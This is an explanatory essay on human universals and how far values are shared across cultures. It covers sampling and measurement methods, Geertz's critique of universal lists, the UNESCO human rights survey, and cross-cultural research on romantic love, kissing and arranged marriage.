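# Human universals and how much of what people value is shared across cultures

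## What counts as a human universal, and how sharing is measured

A human universal is a feature of behaviour, thought, language or social life that appears in every human population on record. Anthropologists have proposed hundreds, including music, play and gossip. The fact that people everywhere love, play and sing does not directly imply that they want the same things. Two peoples may both sing, but one may prize song above almost everything while the other leaves it to children, and neither may like the other's songs.

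Scholars began comparing societies systematically in the nineteenth century. Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, describes how Charles Darwin wrote to correspondents around the world about facial expressions, while Edward Tylor and James Frazer looked for common patterns in customs. In the first half of the twentieth century, most anthropologists turned to studying what made each culture distinct. Interest in universals returned with Noam Chomsky's theory of a universal grammar, Paul Ekman's work on emotions and, in 1991, Donald Brown's book *Human Universals*. Several of the best-known claims from that revival are now disputed.

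### Kinds of universal

In *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, Brown (2004) distinguishes five kinds of universal. An absolute universal, such as tool use, appears among all peoples known to ethnography and history. A near-universal, such as making fire, has a few known or suspected exceptions. There are good reports of peoples who used fire but did not know how to make it. A conditional universal is an if-then rule. For example, if a culture prefers one hand for greetings and oaths, which not all do, it prefers the right.

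A statistical universal is a trait that appears in unrelated societies much more often than expected by chance, though it may be far from universal. In Brown's example, a surprising number of unrelated languages name the pupil of the eye with a word for a little person, apparently because people see a small reflection of themselves in other people's eyes. Singh uses the term for any trait above a threshold fixed in advance. Lastly, a universal pool is a limited set of options from which each society draws. For example, every spoken language uses some of a finite set of possible speech sounds, and the selection can differ considerably between languages.

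Brown adds two distinctions that matter for values. First, some universals belong to societies but not to each of their members. All societies have music and dance, but many individuals neither dance nor make music. Second, a people can have a trait without having a concept of it, as when their language has grammar but they have no concept of grammar. Anthropologists call the trait itself "etic" and the locally recognised one "emic", and Brown suspects that emic universals are much rarer. Similarly, people can pursue a good without naming, praising or teaching it. An observer might record that pursuit where a questionnaire would miss it because the people have no word for the good.

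### Shared capacities and varying behaviour

A psychological universal is a capacity or disposition that all typically developing people have, even where the behaviour it supports is missing. Singh gives the example of lullabies. The Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost them, but the capacity to produce and respond to them looks universal. Counting behaviour alone can therefore understate what people have in common.

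A related idea in biology is the "reaction norm", the range of forms that one set of genes can produce across different environments. Brown illustrates the general pattern with calluses, which not everyone has but which sustained friction produces on anyone's hands. Singh applies the idea to jealousy, whose severity differs a great deal between societies. Part of that variation seems to be related to how much fathers invest in their children and how certain they can be of paternity. On this account, people share a disposition whose expression varies with their circumstances.

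In a 2005 paper on psychological universals, the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed a scale with four levels. A made-up example, the wish to win a contest, can illustrate each level.

- The wish would be *nonuniversal* if some peoples simply lacked it, as most people lack the mental arithmetic of a trained abacus user.
- It would be an *existential universal* if everyone could feel it but it did different work in different places, settling rank in one society and entertaining guests in another.
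- It would be a *functional universal* if it did the same work everywhere, say driving people to practise a skill, but came far more readily in some places. One people might feel it at the slightest prompt and another only at a yearly festival.
- It would be an *accessibility universal* if it did the same work everywhere and came equally readily.

Showing that people in every society can feel a particular wish establishes only an existential universal, the weakest kind on the scale. Many claims about shared human nature rest on evidence of roughly that strength.

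### Presence, rank and form

Three tests distinguish the ways people might share a good such as love, beauty or curiosity. The test of presence is whether people in every society value the good. The test of rank is whether they give it similar weight when it competes with other goods. The test of form is whether they value the same versions of it, such as the same songs, the same kind of marriage or the same questions worth asking.

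A good can be present in every culture but vary in rank and form. Brown gives reasons to expect this. Human dispositions can conflict, so behaviour is a compromise between them, and local conditions influence that compromise. For example, people everywhere want food and the approval of their companions, but members of some communities go hungry for a time to keep the approval of those fasting with them. Both wants are still present, but their rank varies. Form varies because people can reach a small number of goals by an almost unlimited number of means, and cultures settle on different means.

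The amount of sharing found also depends on how specifically each good is described. Tools are universal, as are pounders, cutters and containers, but no particular container design is. A researcher can therefore usually find agreement by using broader categories, or disagreement by using narrower ones. A shared core of values is thick if people agree on many goods, their ranking and their forms, and thin if they agree only on the broad categories.

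Presence, rank and form are tested with different kinds of evidence. Ethnographies, written by anthropologists who lived with the people they describe, are good for showing whether something is present in a culture. Finding out how people rank goods requires choices or surveys that set those goods against one another. The most direct way to test whether cultures share a form is to have members of one culture judge the songs, faces or conduct of another.

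### Samples of societies

Nobody can examine every society, so every claim of universality rests on a sample. Brown concedes that the sampling has usually not been rigorous, and that the descriptions come from different observers, sometimes working decades apart.

The best-known attempt at a better sample is the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 societies. Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, started with an analysis of more than 1,250 societies, grouped those with similar languages and cultures into about 200 provinces, and generally took one well-described society from each. They then assigned each society a place and a date, usually the community where the main ethnographer had worked, so that researchers would not mix reports from different generations or subgroups. The sample ranges from the Babylonians of about 1750 BC to peoples anthropologists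 visited in the 1960s, but 143 of the 186 dates fall between 1851 and 1950.

Researchers often take their texts from eHRAF, an online archive of ethnographies. APU Libraries says it holds over a million pages on more than 400 cultural, ethnic, religious and national groups. Anthropologists index each paragraph by subject, so a researcher can find, for example, every passage on infant care. A search that finds nothing for a society is hard to interpret, because the practice may be absent or the ethnographer may not have thought it worth writing down.

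A deeper difficulty is that societies that share ancestors or borrow from their neighbours are not independent cases. This is called Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s against an early statistical study of marriage customs. *From Text to Thought*, an article on the analysis of language in psychology, gives the example of Italy and Spain, which researchers often count as separate cases although Italian and Spanish vocabularies overlap by 80% and the societies share a recent common ancestry.

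Murdock and White measured how independent the societies in their own sample were. They arranged the 186 societies in a chain, placing each next to its closest geographical and cultural neighbours, and scored pairs for difference in language, economy, political organisation and rules of descent. Scores ran from 0, a match on all four, to 8, the greatest possible difference. Random pairs would average 5.80. Adjacent societies averaged 4.18, and the average came within the range expected by chance only when the pairs were nine places apart. A sample free of historical influence would therefore hold only about 20 societies, which Murdock and White judged too few for reliable correlations.

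Instead of using a smaller sample, researchers can correct statistically for common descent and geographical closeness. Many proposed universals in linguistics have lost support after this correction. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) tested 191 conditional universals of grammar, such as the rule that languages which put the verb after the object tend to put words like "for" after the noun. When they treated languages as independent, 174 of the 191 held. After the correction, 89 did. They then checked whether the paired features had also tended to change together over the history of language families, and 60 universals passed both analyses.

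Researchers who study values have been slower to make such corrections. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 50 highly cited articles that compared nations on cultural values. Only 8% of the articles controlled for the links between nations in any of their analyses. When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published correlations involving values or economic development, half of the estimates were compatible with no association.

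Galton's problem arises when someone treats a trait's presence in 186 societies as 186 separate pieces of evidence for a cause, such as a common human disposition. It doesn't affect the count itself, which is correct however closely related the societies are. A few very distant societies can be stronger evidence for a common disposition than many neighbouring ones. Brown points to film that Australian prospectors shot in the 1930s in a New Guinea valley that no outsider had entered before. The prospectors and the valley's inhabitants differed strikingly, but they also had much in common that borrowing could hardly explain.

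### Samples of people

Murdock and White left out the main colonising nations of Europe, including the English and French, because those nations had already influenced so many of the peoples they governed. Psychologists, by contrast, have studied those nations and their offshoots more than any other peoples. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009), in *The Weirdest People in the World*, called the usual participants WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, over 90% of participants in experiments still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries, with 70% from the United States alone. Petrutiu (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023 and found that Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together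 supplied 8.7% of them.

The narrowness has produced errors. For example, Western thinkers since Aristotle have supposed that people everywhere communicate best about what they see and hear, and worst about what they smell. Singh reports that an international team compared 20 languages and found no ranking of the senses that held across all of them.

### Comparing answers across countries

Surveys reach far more people than ethnographers can, but the answers are comparable only if the questions work the same way in each place. Statisticians call this condition measurement invariance. A common model treats a person's answer to one question as

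answer = *a* + *b* × (strength of the value) + error

where *a* is the answer that someone with a value strength of zero would tend to give, and *b* is how steeply answers rise as the value gets stronger. The weakest form of invariance requires only that the same questions cluster together in each group. If *b* is also equal across groups, researchers can compare how the value relates to other things, such as age or income. Comparing the groups' averages requires *a* to be equal as well.

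A very generous person in a village where everybody is kin may truthfully disagree with the statement "I often help strangers", because strangers seldom come by. The village's *a* is lower, and a naive comparison would make the villagers seem less generous than city people. Even the weakest form of invariance can fail. In rich industrial countries, answers to personality questionnaires commonly fall into five broad dimensions, but Singh notes that they fell into two among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia.

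Once the answers are comparable, a single figure can express how far differences in values follow national lines. The between-country share of variance, or intraclass correlation (ICC), is

ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

Here *B* is the variance of the country averages and *W* is the average variance among individuals within a country. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose two countries have four inhabitants each, who each rate the importance of curiosity from 0 to 10.

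| Country | Ratings | Average | Variance within the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 8, 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 6, 6, 10, 10 | 8 | 4 |

The overall average is 7, and each country's average is one point away from it, so *B* is 1. *W* is 4, so the ICC is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The other 80% of the variance is among people in the same country. In a quarter of the possible pairs of one person from each country, the person from A cares more about curiosity, even though B's average is two points higher.

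A low ICC doesn't show that people agree. If half of each country answered 0 and the other half 10, the ICC would be zero, but people would be as divided as the scale allows. Flaws in the questionnaire also affect the ICC. Careless or random answers add to *W* and lower the ICC, whereas a question with a different *a* in each country can add to *B* and make an effect of wording look like a difference in values.

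### Why a trait can be everywhere without being innate

Some traits are shared by all peoples without being innate. An innate trait develops in any normal human environment without anyone having to teach it, as smiling probably does.

A practice can become universal through diffusion, which means it spreads by migration or borrowing. Dogs live alongside people almost everywhere because people took them along or got them from neighbours. Brown thinks that tool making, cooking and the use of fire go back to the earliest human populations and travelled with them. Universals can also arise because people everywhere face similar circumstances. Kinship terms everywhere reflect the facts of sexual reproduction, and people can observe who gave birth to whom without an inborn vocabulary of kinship.

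Convergent cultural evolution is harder to recognise. Separate societies with similar problems and similar minds may arrive at similar practices through many small changes over generations. The grammatical patterns that Verkerk and colleagues confirmed seem to be an example. Languages in different families have repeatedly changed towards them, which inheritance from a single ancestor would not explain. Human psychology still plays a part in such cases by influencing what people keep and pass on, but it need not contain the finished practice.

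These explanations can all be partly true of one trait, and Singh writes that researchers still struggle to separate biology from cultural transmission in music. Diffusion is an especially plausible explanation for shared values. Murdock and White preferred early dates for their societies because contact with Europeans had been making cultures more alike for centuries, and people who answer surveys today may share schooling, religions and films. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence of a common disposition than the same agreement among small-scale societies (communities of foragers, herders or small farmers with little state control and little market trade) that have had little contact with one another or with the wider world.

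## Lists of universals and the charge that they are empty

After Tylor and Frazer compared customs from around the world, a minority of twentieth-century anthropologists tried to list what all cultures contain. Clifford Geertz attacked the whole enterprise in his 1965 essay *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, which traced it from Clark Wissler's "universal cultural pattern" in the 1920s to George Murdock's "common denominators of culture" in the 1940s.

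Murdock, who later helped to build the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, published his list of more than 60 universals in 1945. *66 universals of culture* reprints entries including funeral rites, games, hospitality, joking, property rights, soul concepts and weather control. Nearly all the entries are customs or institutions that a visitor could observe, and the list does not include war, envy or revenge.

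### The Universal People

Most anthropologists of the time were more interested in differences, and some of their best-known studies described societies that lacked a supposed universal. In *Human Universals (1991)*, an essay looking back on the book of that name, Brown recalls how fieldworkers overturned three of these reports in the early 1980s. Deborah Gewertz rejected Margaret Mead's claim that women dominated men among the Tchambuli of New Guinea. Ekkehart Malotki showed that the Hopi of Arizona did have a sense of time, which Benjamin Lee Whorf had denied. Derek Freeman disputed Mead's account of Samoa as a place where adolescents grew up without stress. Freeman later claimed that Mead's informants had hoaxed her. Brown thinks that Paul Shankman effectively refuted that claim, but that Freeman's original criticism still stands.

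Brown shared the usual scepticism about universals until he lost a bet. In a note for The Human Journey, an educational website, he explains that at a seminar they taught together, his colleague Donald Symons presented a list of sex differences supposedly found in all cultures. Brown bet that he could find a recorded society that reversed every one of them. Losing made him question the relativism he had taken for granted. It didn't show that each difference was universal, because a society that reversed only some of them would not have won him the bet.

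Brown nearly abandoned the book because so much new work on universals was appearing. He changed his mind when he thought of presenting the universals as an ethnography of an imaginary tribe, the "Universal People", whose customs and habits of mind are those found in every known society. That chapter became the best-known part of the book, and in 2002 the psychologist Steven Pinker printed a slightly modified list in *The Blank Slate*. Brown has since come to doubt some entries. He would now reconsider the Oedipus complex, for example, and he notes that researchers have revised the claims about colour words.

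### Universals that nobody admires

The version of the list in Pinker's book (Brown, 2002, *Human Universals*) has more than 300 entries in alphabetical order. A sample of them falls roughly into four groups.

| Kind of entry | Examples |
|---|---|
| Goods | affection, play, music, hospitality, food sharing, hope |
| Institutions and customs | marriage, government, inheritance rules, trade, death rituals |
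| Mental abilities | memory, counting, planning, classifying plants, the logical notion of "not" |
| Evils | conflict, envy, rape, revenge, ethnocentrism, using language to mislead |

The last group is as universal as the first, so a trait's presence in every culture is not evidence that anybody values it. People often disapprove of what they do, and Brown's list records some of that disapproval, with entries for rape and its prohibition, and for conflict and its mediation. Revenge is harder to classify, because an outsider may see it as an evil while the avenger's family sees it as a duty.

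Ethnocentrism, the habit of judging other peoples by the standards of one's own, raises a different problem, because a shared disposition can cause disagreement about values. Two peoples who each think their own customs are best have this habit in common, and it sets them against each other.

Even for things people value, the list records only that they occur in every culture, not how people rank them or what forms they take. Tickling and fairness each have one line, and a single entry for music covers every people's songs.

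### Geertz's dilemma

Geertz thought most entries on these lists failed even as claims that something exists in every culture. He used religion as his example. If the word means a people's most fundamental orientation to reality, every people may well have one. But that definition covers both the Aztecs, who cut the hearts out of living victims, and the Zuni of New Mexico, who danced to ask kindly gods for rain. If the definition includes what the Aztecs believed and did, the Zuni no longer fit it. Religion is therefore either an empty heading or, once it has specific content, not universal. Geertz extended the argument to marriage, trade and even shelter, and called them "fake universals", a term he borrowed from the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber.

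Geertz was especially scornful of Clyde Kluckhohn's attempt to find agreement between the Zuni, who prized restraint, and the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, who encouraged people to show off. Kluckhohn wrote that both were loyal to a universal value, prizing the norms of one's own culture. Geertz called this "sheer evasion". The value Kluckhohn described is also close to ethnocentrism, so it could equally explain why the Zuni and the Kwakiutl might dislike each other's manners.

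Geertz also objected that list-makers explained universals by matching them loosely to human needs, such as dining customs to metabolism, without saying how the need produced the custom. He argued too that the most common features need not be the most revealing. Most people don't have sickle-cell anaemia, but biologists have learned a great deal about human genetics from it. In the same way, Geertz argued, Balinese trance might reveal more about human beings than the fact that everyone has some religion.

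The simplest reply is that many of Brown's entries have definite content. They include wariness around snakes, a preference for sweet foods and husbands who are on average older than their wives, and if Brown has the record right, these occur everywhere. Geertz's dilemma is therefore not logically necessary. However, the entries with the most definite content are often the least important to people, so they do little to establish a thick core of shared values. Marriage, religion and aesthetics matter much more in most people's lives than sweets do, but they are the sort of broad headings that Geertz had in mind.

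Evolutionary psychologists, and Brown with them, give a more ambitious answer by looking for universals in the mechanisms of the mind, which can produce different customs in different conditions. Some customs may be by-products of a mechanism that evolved for another purpose. Brown cites Lawrence Hirschfeld's proposal that people have a mechanism for sorting others into kinds, such as kin, sexes and occupations. It would have evolved when hardly anyone travelled far enough to meet people of another race, but it may now make racial thinking easy to learn. On this view, racial categories could differ greatly between societies even though the mechanism was the same.

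Geertz could have accepted part of this, since he also wanted anthropologists to look for processes beneath the surface. He and Brown disagree about how specific the inherited part is. Geertz believed that genes supply very general capacities, which are almost useless until a particular culture completes them. Brown thinks that natural selection has built many mechanisms, each designed for a particular problem. If Geertz is right, inheritance leaves people's values largely open, whereas Brown's view implies that people inherit some goals and cultures differ mostly in how they pursue them.

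### The incest taboo as a test

The incest taboo is on both Murdock's list and Brown's, and anthropologists have argued about it for over a century. Geertz's dilemma applies well to an entry this general. If incest means sex with anyone the local people consider too closely related, the taboo has little content, because peoples disagree about who is too close. If it means sex between brothers and sisters, the taboo is not universal, because brothers and sisters married each other in Roman Egypt, as the sociologist Keith Hopkins described in 1980.

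However, Brown's list also has a narrower entry, that people everywhere find incest between mother and son unthinkable or forbid it. This entry is not empty, and as far as Brown knows, it is true.

The evolutionary answer adds a mechanism. Edvard Westermarck, a Finnish anthropologist, proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood usually feel little sexual interest in each other as adults. Many other animals also avoid mating with close kin. Westermarck's idea could be proved wrong, because it predicts that unrelated children raised together will feel the same indifference. Arthur Wolf tested this prediction in Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl to be their son's future wife. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples.

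This link between a disposition and a custom is much tighter than the ones Geertz complained about, but it still leaves a lot unexplained. Early closeness can't account for rules about distant cousins who have hardly met. The Egyptian marriages are also hard to reconcile with it, since most of those couples presumably grew up in the same house. On this entry, Brown and the evolutionists seem right that there is a shared core with real content, but Geertz seems right that it is small compared with the rules that determine whom a particular person may marry.

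### Thin agreement and deep disagreement

Several philosophers have defended broad moral headings without claiming that they contain much. Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994) opens with a picture of demonstrators in Prague in 1989, some of whose signs read simply "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer understood the signs and sympathised, although he and the demonstrators might have disagreed about the details of a just society. The demonstrators wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and official lies, which people with very different moralities can recognise as wrongs. In his view, people begin with the full, thick morality of their own society, rather than starting with this thin morality and adding to it. The thin part becomes visible when a crisis gives them a common enemy.

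Martha Nussbaum's essay *Non-Relative Virtues* (1988) starts from situations that every human life involves, such as facing death, having bodily appetites and dividing scarce resources. Courage then means whatever counts as responding well to danger, so peoples who disagree about courage are at least disagreeing about the same thing. This is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but it establishes only a shared question, which two peoples could go on answering differently forever.

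Michele Moody-Adams asked in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) whether anyone had demonstrated a fundamental moral disagreement between cultures. Richard Brandt had come close in the 1950s with a study of the Hopi. He found that Hopi adults tolerated children's rough and often fatal games with captured birds, and he could not trace this tolerance to any special belief about what birds feel. Moody-Adams replied that such studies can't easily rule out subtler differences in how people understand an act. She also doubted that a whole culture holds a single moral view for an anthropologist to report. Her demanding standard applies equally to claims of agreement. Brown lists a ban on murder as universal, but peoples who all forbid murder may count different killings as murder.

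### The human rights declaration of 1948

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. While a commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt was preparing it, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, ran a survey to find principles to base it on. The anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) that the agency sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires in 1947 and got about 60 replies. The Indian political scientist S. V. Puntambekar sent a Hindu list that included freedom from violence and want alongside virtues such as compassion. The British critic Herbert Read answered that rights did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale. Most of the commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey, and the commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing UNESCO's report.

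Half a century later, some scholars cited the survey as proof that all cultures share the principles behind the declaration. Goodale considers that implausible in *Letters to the Contrary*. Fewer than half of those invited replied, and even if all the prominent intellectuals had agreed, that would have been weak evidence of what their peoples valued.

Goodale also found a letter showing that the American Anthropological Association's objection, its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), began as a reply to this survey. Melville Herskovits wrote the reply and then revised it for the association, whose president was Kluckhohn. The statement asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without simply expressing the values of Western Europe and America. It said that "standards and values are relative to the culture from which they derive". It denied that societies share the same forms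 of morality, but it also accepted that every society has ideas of right and wrong, and it accused Western powers of overlooking a "hard core of similarities between cultures".

The anthropologists proposed that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom. This offers little to someone whose society defines freedom in a way that excludes them. The anthropologists hoped that a people's underlying values would restrain an oppressive government, but gave no reason to expect that those values would always oppose it. In a later declaration, the American Anthropological Association changed its position, taking the Universal Declaration as its baseline and accepting a duty to protest when a society denies its own members the chance to realise their humanity.

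The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who served as ambassador to UNESCO, explained differently how a common list was possible. Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* quotes his story of a meeting at which someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had accepted the same draft. They replied that "we agree on these rights provided we are not asked why". *Natural Law and Human Rights* (McInerny, 1991) explains that Maritain believed natural law was the true foundation of the rights, but that people could accept them in practice without accepting his theory. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in Dissent's *A World Consensus on Human Rights?*, similarly describes a genuine international consensus as one in which each group justifies the common norms from its own view of the world.

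Such agreement is valuable to people who have to live together, but it is likely to weaken when two of the listed rights conflict. One delegate might accept free speech and religious freedom because she values individual choice, and another because he thinks God requires them. They can sign the same document, but when a newspaper mocks a prophet, they will probably disagree about which right should take priority. To resolve that disagreement, they will need to discuss the reasons they had agreed not to discuss.

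## Romantic love and parental care in the ethnographic record and surveys

Until the 1990s, most anthropologists thought that romantic love was unique to Europe and its offshoots. The historian Lawrence Stone allowed that it might have arisen elsewhere, but only among elites with the leisure to cultivate their feelings. If he was right, romantic love could not be among the core values that cultures share.

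### Love in 166 societies

Jankowiak and Fischer (1992), in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love*, tested this belief on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. They defined romantic love as an intense attraction in which someone idealises another person, in an erotic context, and expects the feeling to last for some time. The definition leaves out lust and also the calmer affection of long-married couples. They dropped 20 of the 186 societies, mainly because the sources were unreliable or did not discuss courtship, marriage or family life. In the other 166, they looked for five signs of love during the first two years of a relationship:

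- a description of personal anguish and longing
- love songs or folklore that bring out the lovers' motives
- elopement out of mutual affection
- a local person's statement that passionate love exists
- the ethnographer's own statement that it does

Jankowiak and Fischer counted romantic love as present in a society if they found any one of their indicators, and they found at least one in 147 of 166 societies (88.5%). Nisa, a !Kung woman of the Kalahari, told her ethnographer that when two people come together "their hearts are on fire", and that the fire later cools.

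The 19 negative cases are weak evidence that love was missing. Only Allan Holmberg, who worked with the Siriono of Bolivia, distinguished love from lust and then denied that the people felt love. The other 18 sources mentioned sexual affairs without exploring why people had them. Jankowiak and Fischer could find no folklore for the seven African societies among the 19. Leaving out the 18 societies whose sources didn't address love would raise the figure to 147 out of 148, but this would be too generous. Ethnographers seldom write that a feeling is absent, so a count that excludes such societies will nearly always be close to 100%.

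Jankowiak and Fischer counted love as absent if an ethnographer reported elopements but not the couples' motives. Their coding was otherwise lenient, since a single folktale was enough to count love as present. In two cases they even overruled an ethnographer who had denied that love existed, because the same source contained a tale or incident of passionate involvement. But a tale may have come from a neighbouring people, or parents may tell it as a warning.

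The count is good evidence that people in nearly all societies can fall in love, which makes love at least an existential universal. It's much weaker evidence that they value love, since some of the lovers in these accounts faced severe punishment. It also doesn't measure how common love is within a society. Jankowiak and Fischer suspected that a larger proportion of Americans than of Yanomamo or Tiv fall in love, but noted that hardly anyone had studied the question.

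### Kissing

Romantic kissing is much less widespread than romantic love. Jankowiak, Volsche and Garcia (2015), in *Is the Romantic–Sexual Kiss a Near Human Universal?*, found lip-to-lip kissing between lovers in only 46% of 168 cultures. It was more common in societies with distinct social classes. According to New Savanna's *Romantic kissing is not universal* (2020), no ethnographer of foragers or small farmers in sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea or Amazonia reported seeing it. Foragers in the Arctic are an exception, since couples kiss in nine of the 11 communities there. Jankowiak and colleagues write in Sapiens' *The Half of the World That Doesn't Make Out* that the Thonga of southern Africa were disgusted when they first saw Europeans kissing in 1890.

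Jankowiak treated gaps in the record differently in the two studies. In 1992 he and Fischer attributed them to oversight by the ethnographers, whereas in 2015 he and his colleagues counted them as evidence that couples did not kiss. As a precaution, the 2015 team looked for accounts that mentioned parents kissing children but not couples kissing each other. An ethnographer who noticed one kind of kiss would probably have noticed the other, unless couples kissed only in private. The true figure may therefore be higher than 46%, but the reports of disgust make a figure near 100% hard to believe.

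Kissing may nevertheless be very old. The University of Oxford's *Ape ancestors and Neanderthals likely kissed, new analysis finds* (2025) describes research that traces kissing to a common ancestor of humans and the other large apes about 21 million years ago. If that is right, people everywhere may have inherited a tendency to kiss that many cultures have dropped or redirected.

### Love as a reason to marry

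People can know about love and still think it is a bad reason to marry. In *Love, Marriage, Family Organization and the Puzzle of Neolocality in Non-Industrial Societies*, De Munck, Korotayev and Ustyuzhanin (2022) rated 109 non-industrial societies on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| No love | No evidence of romantic love as a cultural form | 17 |
| Low | Love is present but is not a normal criterion for marriage | 39 |
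| Medium | Love is prevalent but is not a criterion for marriage | 33 |
| High | Love is a criterion for marriage | 20 |

Love was a criterion for marriage in fewer than a fifth of the societies. The Santal of India received a low rating, although they have many love songs and Santal boys say they burn with heat when they think of their girls.

The 17 societies without love are harder to reconcile with the 1992 results. In almost all of them, an ethnographer had explicitly reported that the people had no concept of romantic love, whereas Jankowiak and Fischer found only one clear denial that they accepted. This is partly because the two teams were looking for different things. De Munck and colleagues wanted a recognised cultural form and would not accept folktales or love poems without evidence from behaviour. Jankowiak and Fischer wanted any sign that somebody had felt love, which people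 can do without having a concept of it. Ethnographers can also misread reticence. When Caroline Bledsoe asked Kpelle women in Liberia whether it was better to be married or single, none of them mentioned love or companionship, but she thought embarrassment might have influenced their answers.

Love was less often a basis for marriage in societies where polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, was widespread. It was rated absent as a basis for marriage in 12 of the 33 societies with widespread polygyny and in one of the 23 strictly monogamous ones. It was rated high in three of the polygynous societies and seven of the monogamous ones. De Munck and Korotayev had earlier found that love was a more common basis for marriage where women had higher status. These are correlations, and the statistical model in the 2022 study included features of family organisation but did not correct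 for shared ancestry, so Galton's problem remains.

### Surveys of the importance of love

A survey can test the rank of love more directly by making people choose between love and other things they want. For *Love as a Commitment Device*, Kowal, Bode and colleagues (2024) asked 86,310 people in 90 countries to imagine meeting someone who had all the qualities they desired but whom they did not love, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to marry that person. In nearly every country, people were on average unwilling. This agrees with an older survey by the psychologist David Buss, in which more than 10,000 people from 33 countries judged 18 characteristics of a possible mate, and both men and women put love first.

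Kowal and colleagues report that differences between countries accounted for 7.3% of the variance among individuals. The model already adjusted for each country's level of development, so the full share is presumably somewhat larger. Even so, people disagreed about love almost as much with their compatriots as with foreigners.

People in more developed countries valued love more, but within countries, poorer respondents valued it slightly more than richer ones. Kowal and colleagues suggest that films and popular culture in modernised countries present love as one of the main goals of life. If so, a culture can lead people to place more value on something they already valued.

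The sample probably makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Respondents were 30 years old on average, two-thirds were women and 35% were students. Nearly all answered online, and many heard of the survey through social media or university mailing lists. A student in Lagos and a student in Warsaw may have more in common with each other than either has with a 70-year-old farmer in their own country. The question is also ambiguous, since someone who objects to marriage gives the same answer as someone who insists on love. Kowal and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because people in Norway and Sweden, where marriage rates are low, answered much like people in equally developed countries with higher rates.

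In *Cross-cultural data on romantic love and mate preferences*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025) released a larger dataset of 117,293 people in 175 countries. It comes from the same round of surveys in 2021, so it isn't independent confirmation. The number of countries also overstates the survey's coverage, since 78 of them supplied fewer than 30 people each.

*Modernization, collectivism, and gender equality predict love experiences in 45 countries* (Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 9,474 people about intimacy, passion and commitment towards their partners. The survey measured how much love people felt, not how much they valued it. Average scores rose with a country's development but dipped among the most developed countries. After allowing for development, climate and a few other factors, only 3.5% of the variance was between countries.

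The results of these studies are hard to combine because researchers use the same words for different things. Bode (2026), in *Use of the term "romantic love"*, complains that some mean only the intense state common at the start of a relationship, while others mean any love between partners. Jankowiak and Fischer used the narrow sense. Questionnaires on couples' intimacy and commitment use the broad one, so a devoted couple who stopped daydreaming about each other long ago can still score highly.

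### Love in arranged marriages

If love had to come before marriage, people whose families chose their spouses should have less of it. Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Love Components in Free-Choice and Arranged Marriages Among Five Non-Western Populations*, compared 598 married people from five mostly rural populations. Interviewers read a short questionnaire aloud and scored the answers from 1 (no love) to 3 (certain love). The averages for intimacy were:

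| Population | Chose their spouse | Arranged marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Bhotiya (Himalayas) | 2.99 (42 people) | 2.94 (68) |
| Igbo (Nigeria) | 2.81 (15) | 2.87 (83) |
| Kimeru (Kenya) | 2.86 (107) | 2.74 (17) |
| Meru (Tanzania, women only) | 2.52 (21) | 2.75 (97) |
| Tsimane' (Bolivia) | 2.71 (48) | 2.51 (100) |

Across the whole sample, intimacy, passion and commitment did not differ significantly between people in arranged marriages and people who had chosen their spouses. Bhotiya and Tsimane' who had chosen their spouses reported somewhat more intimacy, but among the Meru, women in arranged marriages reported somewhat more.

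A three-point scale makes differences hard to detect, especially when most people answer near the top, and every Bhotiya participant gave the highest possible score for commitment. People may also have been reluctant to tell a visiting researcher that they did not love their spouse, and the sample excluded couples who had separated. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that arranged marriages are generally loveless. They suggest that many people who want affection from a spouse find it, whether the marriage was arranged or self-chosen, although they don't show which kind of marriage people would prefer.

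### Pair bonds

Evolutionary researchers explain why love is so widespread by linking it to the pair bond, an attachment between two mates that outlasts a single cycle of reproduction. Such bonds are common in birds but rare in mammals, and among the great apes only humans form them. A human child needs years of demanding care, so a parent benefits from a partner who stays. But a purely calculating partner would leave as soon as someone better came along. The economist Robert Frank proposed that love solves this problem because people in love lose interest in the alternatives, and their partners can see that they have.

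Kowal and colleagues reasoned that if love secures commitment, the people who would lose most from a separation should value it most. As they predicted, women, poorer people and people with more children valued love more, though the last two effects were very small. But the same reasoning seems to imply that people in poor countries should value love more, and they valued it less. The pair-bond account is therefore better at explaining why love is present nearly everywhere than how highly people rank it.

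The account allows lasting unions to have bases other than love. Bode and Kushnick (2021), in *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love*, describe love as a collection of adaptations and by-products that help people choose a mate, court, have sex and stay together. In *Sex differences in romantic love*, Bode, Luoto and Kavanagh (2025) add that arranged marriage is another way of forming a pair bond. The account also allows a person to have more than one bond. Polygyny occurred at least occasionally in 85 of the 109 societies in de Munck's sample.

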